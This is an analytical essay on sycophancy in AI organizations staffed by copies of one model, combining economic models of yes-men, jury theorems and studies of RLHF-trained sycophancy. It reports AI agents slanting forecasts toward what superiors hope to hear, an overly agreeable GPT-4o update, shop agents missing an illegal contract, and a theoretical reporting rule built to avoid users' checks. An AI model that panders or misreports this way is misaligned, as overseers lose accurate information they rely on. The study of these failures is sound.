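# Correlated pandering in organizations staffed by copies of one AI model

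## Organizations staffed by copies of one model

Correlated pandering occurs when many subordinates slant their reports in the same direction, toward what a superior hopes to hear. Economists and historians have long studied how people who want to please a boss distort the information they pass up and push policy to extremes, but the subordinates in their accounts are different people. A company that staffs a department with AI can fill every position with the same language model, so any tendency to please evaluators that the model acquired in training will be present in every position.

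A language model is a neural network whose learning is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Running the model means loading those weights onto a computer and giving it text to process. Anyone with enough computers can run a thousand instances of the same model at once, and each running instance is called a copy. Copies share the same weights, but each has its own instructions, its own context (the text it has received and produced so far) and its own random sampling of each next word. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as web search or a code editor.

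### How an AI organization works

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, use the term "AI organization" for a system whose agents take different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal. They built a software team and a consultancy. In the software team, a project manager agent splits a requirements document into sub-tasks and assigns them to coding agents as tickets. The coders work in parallel on shared files, and each asks another coder to approve its work. In the consultancy, a research director, a cost analyst, a web-search intern and others email one another, and a communication director writes the proposal for the client. They tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents each. Within each comparison, the underlying model stayed the same, so only the prompt made one agent a director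 and another an intern.

Commercial products are organized in a similar way. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A lead agent plans the search, starts three to five subagents at once, gives each an objective and a boundary, and combines their results. In the version that Anthropic evaluated, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, so the subagents were copies of each other but not of the lead agent. Correlated pandering can arise whenever the subordinates are copies of each other, whether their superior is a person, a different model or another copy.

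Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that comes closer to being staffed only by copies of one model. In the experiment's second phase, a Claude agent named Claudius ran the shop under an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which used the same underlying model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported back to it. Cash was there partly to stop Claudius from giving money away, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem until a human colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

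Anthropic attributes the overlapping blind spots to the common model and suspects that training for helpfulness caused many of the shop's problems. The evidence is thin because it comes from one shop, where most of the eagerness to please was directed at customers rather than the boss. Still, the onion contract is a fair example of how one copy can fail as a check on another.

### What copies share and what they do not

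Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share all the effects of training, including knowledge, gaps in knowledge, and habits of responding to whoever gives the instructions. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that agents built from the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors. In the tests of *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of one model failed together far more often than independent agents would.

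A model's habits toward a superior matter most here, and Anthropic intends Claude's to carry over when the superior is another copy of Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, treats a Claude agent that directs Claude subagents as their operator or user, the parties whose instructions Claude ordinarily follows. Claude should give an operator's messages roughly the trust that an employee gives a manager. The directing agent should treat what the subagents send back as information, and need not obey any instructions in it. The document describes intended behavior and acknowledges that the model may not always match it.

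Almost everything outside the weights can differ between copies. Each copy has a role prompt and tools, and it may keep its own notes or memory. Random sampling makes runs differ even when the prompts are identical. Early versions of Anthropic's research tool gave subagents a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

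Differences in role can change behavior a good deal. In the consultancy that Shen and colleagues built, agents with a view of the whole project raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed their part without considering them. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business goals when it worked as an organization than when it worked alone, and lower on adherence to its own behavior guidelines. (With the newer Opus 4.5 the gap nearly closed in two of three settings, and the researchers did not find the same general gap in OpenAI's models.)

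Copies of one model can also have different goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two Claude instances, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told to book it to Copenhagen. It is hard to tell in advance whether they will cooperate or compete. Two copies in one company may likewise form different ideas of what their superiors want if one works for the head of sales and the other for the head of finance.

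A supervisor also does not see what a copy has seen. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons: a subagent's context stays with the subagent, its reasoning reaches the supervisor only in part or not at all, and nobody can easily read its intentions from the weights. This holds even when the supervisor runs on the same weights.

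Human staff differ in all these ways, and also in how timid or argumentative they are and in their career incentives. An analyst hoping for promotion has more to lose by delivering bad news than one who is about to retire. Copies have no careers in this sense, so a copy that disappoints its superior doesn't lose a raise. Many instances exist only for a single subtask, with no shared memory and no knowledge of where the subtask fits, as *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) observes.

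The difference between human staff and copies of one model is one of degree. People learn from the same textbooks and copy the same idioms, so a ministry full of graduates of one school partly resembles a ministry of copies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding by Knight and Leveson that human teams make correlated mistakes even when they work independently.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) imagines a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers. Patel claims that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when a person delegates work to someone who knows more about it and wants something else. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Rauba and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that subagents have private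 information and may pursue covert goals.

Pandering fits neither account well because it requires neither a covert goal nor a career to protect. A copy whose only aim is the firm's success may still give its superiors a more optimistic forecast than its evidence supports, if training left it with that habit.

### What counts as pandering

A subordinate panders by moving a report or proposal away from what their own evidence supports and toward the perceived wish, which is the answer they believe the superior hopes to hear. When a model panders to the person or agent it answers, AI researchers call it sycophancy.

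Suppose a sales director asks an agent for next quarter's forecast. The order book and past seasons support a figure of 85, but the director has let slip that she hopes for 100. If the agent reports 88 because of her remark, it has pandered.

An agent that reports 92 because it misread a spreadsheet has made an honest error, but a single report makes this hard to distinguish from pandering, since both produce a figure that is too high. The company can test for pandering by changing the director's stated hope and keeping the evidence the same. If the director had hoped for 70, the agent that misread the spreadsheet would still have reported 92, while the pandering agent would have reported a figure below 85. Nobody can run this test cleanly on human staff, because an analyst would remember the director's original remark. With copies of a model, the company can easily start a fresh instance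 with the same files and a different remark.

Obeying an order is different from pandering. If the director orders a staffing plan for sales of 100, an agent can draw up the plan and add that the evidence supports only 85, which obeys the order without misreporting anything. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to comply with a request while honestly disagreeing with it. It also rules out deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone, which it calls epistemic cowardice. An agent that forecast "strong growth, with some uncertainty" to placate the director would be pandering even though it gave no number.

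Deferring to a colleague is also distinct from pandering to a superior. In one of the software runs, Shen and colleagues saw a coding agent approve a plan that maximized misinformation in a news feed, although the agent had itself written a more balanced algorithm. This was a failure of review, and it would be pandering only if the approval was influenced by what the agent thought its superior wanted.

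Deliberate deception involves trying to create a false belief in someone who would object if they understood what was happening. Some pandering fits this description, such as when an agent works out 85, notes that the director will be unhappy, and writes 88. But a habit of pandering can also bias how the agent weighs the evidence, so that it arrives at 88 and reports it sincerely. The director receives 88 in both cases. Much deception also goes against what the superior wants to hear. A salesman who forecasts 70 so that he can beat the target later is deceiving his director without pandering to her.

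Pandering is harder to identify when the director's hope carries information. She may hope for 100 because she has just signed a large customer. An agent that raises its forecast in response is learning, since its evidence now supports a forecast above 85. Only the part of the increase that goes beyond what the evidence supports counts as pandering.

### The report equation

A single line of algebra captures the definition:

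r = θ + β(w − θ) + ε

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example | Same for every copy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | the subordinate's report | 88 on average | no, because of ε |
| θ | the answer that the subordinate's evidence supports | 85 | if all see the same evidence |
| w | the perceived wish | 100 | if all read the superior alike |
| β | the pull toward the wish: the fraction of the gap between θ and w that the report closes | 0.2 | roughly, since the habit comes from the weights |
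| ε | individual noise, the part of the error that differs between subordinates and averages zero | varies | no |

The gap between wish and evidence is 100 − 85 = 15. The agent closes a fifth of it, so the expected report is 85 + 3 = 88. Individual reports vary around that figure, so one copy might report 86 and another 91. The equation can also be written as r = (1 − β)θ + βw + ε, which shows that the report is a weighted average of four parts evidence to one part wish, plus random error. The agent does not pander when β is 0, and its report reflects only the director's wish and random error when β is 1.

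The value of 0.2 is illustrative, and the straight line is a simplification. It implies that a hope of 135 would raise the forecast to 95, but a real model might shift its forecast toward a plausible hope and not toward an absurd one. The equation also omits honest mistakes that all copies make, such as misreading a table in the same way. Such a mistake would add another constant to the equation. Like the pull toward the wish, it is a shared bias, meaning an error of the same size and direction in every copy.

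Even in this simple version, the director can't tell how much of a report is pandering, because she knows the report r and what she hopes for, but not the evidence θ or the pull β. A report of 88 could come from evidence of 85 and a pull of 0.2, evidence of 88 and no pandering, or evidence of 76 and a pull of 0.5.

In a human department, β varies from person to person. A nervous new hire with a pull of 0.5 would report 92.5 on average, and a colleague about to retire, with a pull of 0, would report 85. If copies of one model held both posts and received the same files and the same hint from the director, both would report about 88.

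A director who distrusts a single forecast can ask for ten and take the average, and with copies the extra nine cost little. Whether the average is closer to 85 depends on how much of their error the copies share. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that neither adding agents nor varying their prompts can remove error common to all of them.

The other question concerns escalation, the step-by-step movement of an organization's actions beyond what the superior asked for. Ambitious people who compete for a director's favor have a reason to outbid each other, so if one forecasts 92, the next may forecast 95. Copies have no promotions to win, so they may lack that motive, but they may also lack a stubborn colleague who would refuse to go along. A department of copies could therefore give its director a worse average forecast than a human staff would, but be slower to go beyond what she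 asked for.

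## Pandering as a strategy and as a trained habit

Economists usually treat pandering as a strategy, in which a worker considers what reward each possible report would bring and picks the most rewarding one. A language model may pander without any such calculation, because training has made pandering a habit. It can therefore continue after pandering is no longer rewarded, when a strategic worker would stop.

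### Prendergast's yes-men

The standard economic account, *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), starts from a problem of motivation. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the steps. A boss needs to estimate some number, and the harder a worker studies it, the more accurate his own estimate becomes. The boss can't see his effort, and nobody will learn the true number in time to judge him by it. She has only a rougher estimate of her own, so she pays him more the closer his report comes to hers.

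This works well if the worker knows nothing about her estimate. They are both trying to estimate the truth, so careful study is his best way to get close to her estimate. It works less well when he can also find out what she thinks.

Suppose the sales forecast comes this time from a human analyst whose bonus is due before the quarter ends. The order book points to sales of 85, with a typical error of 5. The director's private estimate has a typical error of 10. A remark of hers suggests that her estimate is 100, but the analyst's reading of the remark has a typical error of about 11. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the remark should move an honest forecast only a tenth of the way toward 100, to 86.5, because it is weak evidence about sales. It is much better evidence about her estimate, which the analyst should expect to be about 92.5, halfway between 85 and 100. If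 his bonus shrinks with the square of the distance between his report and her estimate, he maximizes his expected bonus by reporting 92.5. The 6 points above the honest forecast are pandering. The honest forecast is 13.5 points below 100, so the pull toward the wish is 6/13.5, or about 0.44.

In this model, the incentive to pander depends on the pay scheme. With a flat wage, the analyst gains nothing by reporting 92.5, but he also has less reason to study the order book. The firm therefore has to trade effort against honesty, and Prendergast shows that it may do best to give up incentive pay to keep the analyst honest. Prendergast also predicts that the firm will centralize decisions more than it otherwise would. Nyman and Cummins argue in *Yes-Men in Tournaments* that competition for promotion can also encourage pandering when supervisors have strong prior opinions.

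Economists dispute how general the trade-off is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. The post on Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the report is in, yet bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that such bosses have bosses too, who judge them by how well their staff agree with them. This explanation is plausible but has no data behind it.

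### Pandering without a boss's opinion to copy

An adviser can pander even when nobody pays him to agree. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an agent who knows the value of several projects and must persuade a superior to fund one. They prefer the same project and differ only over the outside option of funding nothing, which has value to the superior but not to the agent.

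In Che and colleagues' example, project one is worth either 1 or 7, and project two either 4 or 6, with equal chances. Suppose the superior's outside option is worth 5.2. If the agent always recommended the better project, she could infer from a recommendation of project one that it was worth 7, because at 1 it is never the better project. From a recommendation of project two, she could infer only that it was worth 4 or 6, or 5 on average. She would fund project one and refuse project two, although project two has the higher average value before any recommendation (5 against 4). Che and colleagues call project one "conditionally better-looking", meaning that it looks better when an honest agent has recommended it.

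When project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, both sides would rather fund project two, but the agent expects a refusal if he says so. In equilibrium, he recommends project one a third of the time in this case. Because he now recommends project two less often when its value is low, his recommendation of it becomes more credible. The expected value of project two when he recommends it rises to exactly 5.2, and the superior accepts it one time in four. The agent then has no reason to change course, since a one-in-four chance at 4 is worth the same to him as a certain 1. If the outside option is worth more than 5.5, he can't persuade the superior to fund either project.

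The superior has expressed no opinion here, so the perceived wish is whatever she is likely to approve. Che and colleagues find that she can't remove the problem by committing to a better decision rule, because even the best rule without payments leaves some pandering. An AI agent that writes proposals could be in the subordinate's position if only accepted proposals count as successes in its instructions or training.

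### How training on approval leaves a habit

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests and answers. In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

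Like Prendergast's boss, raters often can't check an answer, and they have beliefs of their own. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic preference data, in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference becomes behavior. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common form of preference training.) Suppose that before this stage a share p of the model's answers agree with a user's false claim. Training increases the weight of each answer according to its reward. If the average weight is m₁ for agreeing answers and m₀ for correcting ones, the new share of agreeing answers is

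p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

If agreeing answers get twice the weight, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 33% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree about 2% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest where the model was already unsure.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Approval training therefore pushes toward agreement only on some questions, but often enough to form a habit.

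A model can pander without calculating what a slanted answer will gain, because the optimization happened during training and the running copy carries the result. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for this trained habit inside three small open models. They used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to influence the computation around layer 12, before the model started retrieving an answer at layer 17. Switching off a small set of components that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without a stated opinion.

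The user's opinion appears to affect which answer the model retrieves, rather than making it alter a correct answer it has already retrieved. This fits a habit better than a strategy, at least for short factual answers from small models. A large model that reasons at length before it reports could pander more deliberately. Even in these small models, Chen and colleagues found that different components were involved when the user only asked "Are you sure?".

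### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them excessively. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) recounts reports that the updated model endorsed obviously wrong claims and reinforced worrying beliefs. According to *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), OpenAI attributed the problem partly to training that put too much weight on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

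Millions of people were talking to separate copies of the model when a single change in training made all the copies more eager to please. Withdrawing the update reversed the change in all of them. If a company rewarded its human managers for flattery, the habit would spread unevenly, and the company could not undo it by returning the managers to an earlier state.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of a model's sycophancy can be in place before preference training, although the episode makes approval ratings look like the main cause. The paper tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, after each stage of training. It measured how often they gave up a correct answer under pushback, how often they sided with the user's opinions, and how much they validated users who asked for advice. In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned model's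 sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

This weakens the case that ratings cause pandering, but training on approval may still contribute. Much of the instruction-tuning data was written by stronger models that had themselves been through preference training, so they could have passed on a tendency to agree. The largest late increase that Yang and colleagues found, 11.7 points on the opinion test in OLMo 3, came from a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, which is hard to explain either way. For a department of copies, the stage at which the habit forms matters mainly to whoever tries to fix it, because better raters won't be enough if the example answers teach the same habit.

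### How strong the pull is in current models

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) comes closest to measuring β, the pull toward the wish, directly. It uses 32 prompts for each of 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seems to believe the claim without adding new evidence. Other models rated how much confidence in the claim each prompt and each answer expressed. The score is the slope of the answer's confidence on the user's, times 100. At a score of 20, the answer's confidence moves about a fifth as far as the user's. Confidence is measured in log-odds, where going from 95% to 99% is a much larger change than going from 50% to 55%, so a score does not convert directly into points on a sales forecast.

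| Flagship model, August 2026 | Score in conversation | Score under instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |

The right-hand column is more relevant to subordinates, who mostly receive tasks. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned work than when the user asked a question. In one case, the user asked for signs with a health claim that contained an exaggerated number. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it on the signs. Some deference to instructions is part of the job, so Botas and colleagues counted only prompts where the user clearly needed the truth.

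The ranking of models is more reliable than the scores. The instructional scores differed by 6 to 34 points depending on which of two models did the judging. The test also varies what the user believes, which is a little different from what a superior hopes to hear. Still, how much a department panders will depend heavily on whether the company picks its model from the top or the bottom of this table.

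Agents repeatedly revise their work in response to feedback, which gives them more chances to yield. Jittham asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told each model that it was wrong, whatever it had answered. The models reversed between 15% and 34% of their judgments, and average accuracy fell from about 60% to 54%. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is doubtful, because reversals from right to wrong exceeded reversals from wrong to right by about 13 percentage points, which should have cut accuracy by 13 points, not 6. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also well behind the frontier by 2026, and they had no tools to use or plans to carry out.

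### A reporting policy chosen in advance

Pandering can still be strategic if the company that trains the model, rather than the model itself, does the calculating. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, and a user asks about a topic on which the AI may be less reliable. The user has a prior expectation and doesn't know how reliable the AI is on her topic. The company wants each answer to make her more confident that the AI is as reliable as advertised, and it gains nothing from agreement itself. It commits beforehand to a rule for turning the AI's own assessment into an answer, and the user knows the rule.

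One might expect flattery, but if the user checks all answers at the same rate, the best rule exaggerates. A well-informed source relies more on its evidence and less on what everyone already expected, so its answers are bolder. A weaker model that wants to pass for a strong one must be bolder than its own evidence warrants. With w for what the user expects and θ for the model's honest assessment, the best report is

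r = w + k(θ − w), with k greater than 1

Cheng and Reshidi work through a case in which the advertised source gives its evidence a weight of 0.97 against the prior, while the actual model gives its own evidence a weight of 0.3. If nobody checks, k is about 1.8, so a user who expects 100 when the model's assessment is 85 will hear 73. If she checks a quarter of all answers, k falls to 1.19 and she hears about 82. Even if she checks everything, k is about 1.06. In all three cases the pull in the report equation, 1 − k, is negative, so the report moves away from what she expects.

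The result can reverse when she checks surprising answers more often. Any check tends to hurt the weaker model, because even its honest answers are farther from the truth than those of the advertised source. Answers close to what she expects are now checked less, so the company gains by moving reports toward what she expects. In the same worked case, if the chance of a check rises from zero for an unsurprising answer to a quarter for a very surprising one, the best rule is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's assessments and exaggerates only the most surprising ones.

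Honest reporting is never optimal in this theoretical model, whatever the checking pattern, but sycophancy fades as the AI's real reliability approaches the advertised level. These results are theoretical, and no developer is known to choose a reporting rule this way. They also rely on the strong assumption that users know the rule. The assumption that the developer commits to a rule in advance fits AI well, because a company can't consider each query as it arrives, and training fixes how the AI turns assessments into answers.

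Every copy therefore applies the same rule in every job, the one that suited the users the developer had in mind. In a human department, each analyst learns how his own boss checks reports and slants his to match. With copies, a finance director who checks reports at random would get the same slant as a sales director who checks only the bad news. If the rule exaggerates, all the copies in a department will overstate how surprising their findings are.

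### Which premises hold for copies

Prendergast's first premise, that the superior can't observe the truth, holds for only some AI work. A superior can run tests on code, and she can score a sales forecast once the quarter is over. When she can learn the truth in time, she doesn't need to judge reports by how well they match her own view.

The reward for agreement carries over less directly. Prendergast's remedy is weaker incentive pay, but copies receive no bonus that could be reduced. The model was rewarded for agreement in training, when raters favored answers that matched their own beliefs. A director who announces that she no longer rewards agreement leaves the copies' weights unchanged, and they may never have been responding to the incentive she removed. By Cheng and Reshidi's argument, even a developer that stopped rewarding agreement in training would still want its model to avoid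 scrutiny.

In Prendergast's model, the boss tolerates some flattery because rewarding agreement gets the worker to study the problem. A copy has no leisure to protect, so an AI department has little reason to accept that trade-off. A superior may still read agreement as a sign of careful work, but this is less reliable when the superior is also a copy, because copies tend to make the same errors. Agreement between two people is informative because their errors are mostly separate, so a lazy analyst's guess will usually miss the boss's estimate.

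If both the superior and the subordinate are copies, the superior's estimate is the truth plus c plus e₁, and the subordinate's is the truth plus c plus e₂, where c is the shared bias and e₁ and e₂ are individual noise. The gap between the estimates is e₁ − e₂. The shared bias cancels, so the two can agree closely while both are badly wrong. Careless work may even produce more agreement. If neither has opened the files, both will rely on the same general knowledge, whereas a subordinate that reads them may report an unwelcome number. The onion contract in Anthropic's shop fits this pattern.

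A copy may also need no hint about what its superior thinks when the superior is another copy, because its own first guess is already a good guess at the superior's. Prendergast's boss can protect herself by keeping her estimate secret, and a human director can do the same with AI staff by leaving her hopes out of the prompt. This is easy and probably worth doing, but it should help less when the superior is another copy.

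### Do copies respond to incentives after all?

An economist could object that the habit is not so fixed. Claude Fable 5's score rises from 1 to 19 when a question becomes a task, with no change in its weights. Jittham's models gave different answers depending on what happened after their first reply. If context can change the tendency to pander this much, perhaps a copy works out from its situation what the superior will reward, and panders when that seems worthwhile. Prendergast's model and remedy would then apply after all.

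The objection is right that the weights alone don't determine β, which also depends on context. A company can therefore try to weaken the pull by rewriting the instructions for every copy at once, for example to ask for any doubts about a task's premises, and then measure whether the pull falls.

But sensitivity to context doesn't show that a model responds to incentives, and none of these experiments offered the model anything for agreeing. A model may defer more under instruction because it treats the premise as part of the job, regardless of any reward. A proper test would hold the evidence and the director's hope fixed and vary only the stated stakes. For instance, some copies could be told that the director decides which agents to keep, and others that she will never see who wrote the report. Under Prendergast's account, the first group should lean further toward the director's hope,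 whereas a pure habit would produce no difference between the groups.

Even if the strategic account were clearly correct, copies given the same stakes would tend to reach the same conclusion because they share the same weights. Human staff vary more in how they respond to the same bonus scheme.

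## What averaging removes and what it leaves

A director who asks 25 subordinates for a forecast and averages their answers will usually get closer to the truth than if she had asked one. But averaging doesn't remove their average flattery, even when they are people rather than copies of one model. If they shift their forecasts, on average, a fifth of the way from what the evidence supports toward what she wants to hear, the average of their forecasts will be shifted just as far, no matter how many of them she asks.

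Averaging answers removes individual noise. With a human staff, it also removes the effect of who happens to be asked, since any one person might be a flatterer or a contrarian but a large group contains some of each. Copies of one model all have the same tendency to pander, so asking more of them reduces only the noise.

### Flattery in an average

By the report equation, subordinate i misses the evidence by βᵢ(w − θ) + εᵢ. The average of n reports therefore misses it by the average pull times the gap w − θ, plus the average noise. Suppose that the pull β has mean μ and standard deviation τ across the subordinates the company might have employed, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the mean.)

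The average noise has variance σ²/n, whoever the subordinates are. The expected square of the average pull is its squared mean, μ², plus its variance. For n people drawn independently, that variance is τ²/n. For copies, every βᵢ is the same number, so averaging leaves the variance at τ². The expected squared errors are

independent people: (w − θ)²(μ² + τ²/n) + σ²/n

copies of one model: (w − θ)²(μ² + τ²) + σ²/n

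In the sales example, the evidence supports 85 and the director hopes for 100, so the gap is 15. Let μ be 0.2, τ be 0.3 and σ be 5. A typical flatterer then has a pull of about 0.5, and a typical contrarian about −0.1. The expected squared error is 225 × 0.0436 + 1 = 10.81 for 25 people and 225 × 0.13 + 1 = 30.25 for 25 copies. The square roots, about 3.3 and 5.5, give the typical errors in points of sales.

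| Root-mean-square error | 1 report | 25 reports | Unlimited reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent people | 7.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Copies of one model | 7.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

A single report is equally unreliable from either source. With more reports, the human staff's error falls toward a floor of 3 points, the average pandering (a fifth of 15). The copies' error barely falls below 5.5.

The figure for copies is an average over the models the company might have picked. Once it has picked one, β is fixed, and the average of 25 reports has an expected squared error of (15β)² + 1. The root-mean-square error is therefore 1 for a model with no pull, 3.2 for a pull of 0.2, and 7.6 for a pull of 0.5. A model with a pull of 0.2 does slightly better than the human staff, and the break-even pull is about 0.21. If pulls follow a normal distribution, a little over 40% of the possible models would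 beat the human staff.

Employing copies is therefore more of a gamble than a certain loss, and the company can improve its odds by testing models before choosing one. It may also be able to estimate β and subtract its effect, as a later section discusses.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The comparison assumes that people and models pander equally on average, but the equation doesn't require this. If the available models had an average pull of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a staff of 25 copies would have an error of 1.8, much lower than the human staff's. An average pull of 0 would not be enough if the standard deviation stayed at 0.3, because the error would still be 4.6.

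Assuming that people's pulls are independent understates the human staff's error. A director who promotes flatterers will end up with a staff whose pulls are similar. If the pulls of any two employees correlate at 0.5, the error of 25 people rises from 3.3 to 4.5, about halfway to that of the copies.

Both formulas also measure error against what the evidence supports, not against actual sales. If the order book is typically off by 5 points, as in the earlier example with the human analyst, adding readers cannot correct it. Measured against actual sales, the errors become 6.0 for people and 7.4 for copies, so the human advantage is proportionally smaller.

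Taking the median instead of the mean doesn't remove an error that all the copies share. If every report shifts by the same amount, so do the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They derive a similar formula for a model that answers many questions: the squared overall bias, plus the variance of the error that all copies share on a question, plus the individual variance divided by the number of copies. Only the last term shrinks as copies are added. In their tests on rough numerical estimates, teams of 30 copies had a median error just 1.7% below that of a single copy.

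### How many independent reports a set of copies is worth

The effective number expresses the same limit as a head count. Suppose that each of n reports has error variance v, and that the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of m independent reports would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

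n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, 100 reports are equivalent to 100/60.4, or about 1.7, independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even a million such reports would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling and applies it to panels of language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already analyzed dependent estimates in general and found the upper limits on their precision "remarkably low".

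In the sales example, a single report has a variance of 45.25 around its mean, with 20.25 from the varying pull and 25 from the noise. Copies share the part that comes from the pull, so their errors correlate at 20.25/45.25, or about 0.45. Averaging 25 copies therefore reduces this variance about as much as averaging 2.1 independent people would.

However, the effective number can miss pandering altogether because it measures only variation and leaves out any constant error. Suppose the company uses a model with a pull of 0.2 and its director always hopes for 15 points more than the evidence supports. Reports are then 3 points too high on average, but the copies' errors vary independently around that figure. The correlation between any two copies' errors is 0, so the formula gives an effective number of 25 independent reports for 25 copies.

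Fortuna and Bertalanič found this pattern in real models. Once they subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors of copies in the same team were nearly uncorrelated. The correlation appeared only when they compared errors across questions, because the shared error was large on some and small on others. A company that wants to detect pandering with the effective number should therefore use questions on which the superior's hopes differ, and measure the constant bias separately.

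### What the jury theorem requires

Many reports are votes on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a plan. The classic argument for asking many voters is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that voters are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, adding two voters at a time to an odd-sized group raises the chance that the majority is right, and that chance approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

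Forbidding the voters to confer does not make their votes independent in this sense. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists common causes that make even secret ballots correlate, including shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy or overheated room. Copies of one model also share all of their training, which is another common cause.

One possible repair is to require independence only after fixing the common causes, for example by considering only cases in which the witnesses lied. Votes may well be independent within such a narrow class, but then the assumption that each voter is usually right fails in some classes, because lying witnesses mislead most jurors. Fixing more common causes makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that each voter is usually right, and according to the encyclopedia entry, the two assumptions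 are almost never justified together.

Dietrich and List (2004) apply this to a courtroom in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a more general result. As a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance of circumstances in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. For a department of copies, one such circumstance is having a superior who hopes for the wrong answer.

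### The error floor

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how much error remains. In their model, each agent forms a score

√ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

W is a random factor common to all the agents, and eᵢ is agent i's own random factor. Both have a standard normal distribution. An agent votes correctly if its score falls below a cutoff. If each agent is right with probability p, the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

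In a very large committee, half the individual factors are below 0 and half are above it. The majority is therefore right exactly when √ρ · W alone is below the cutoff. The chance that the majority is wrong is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

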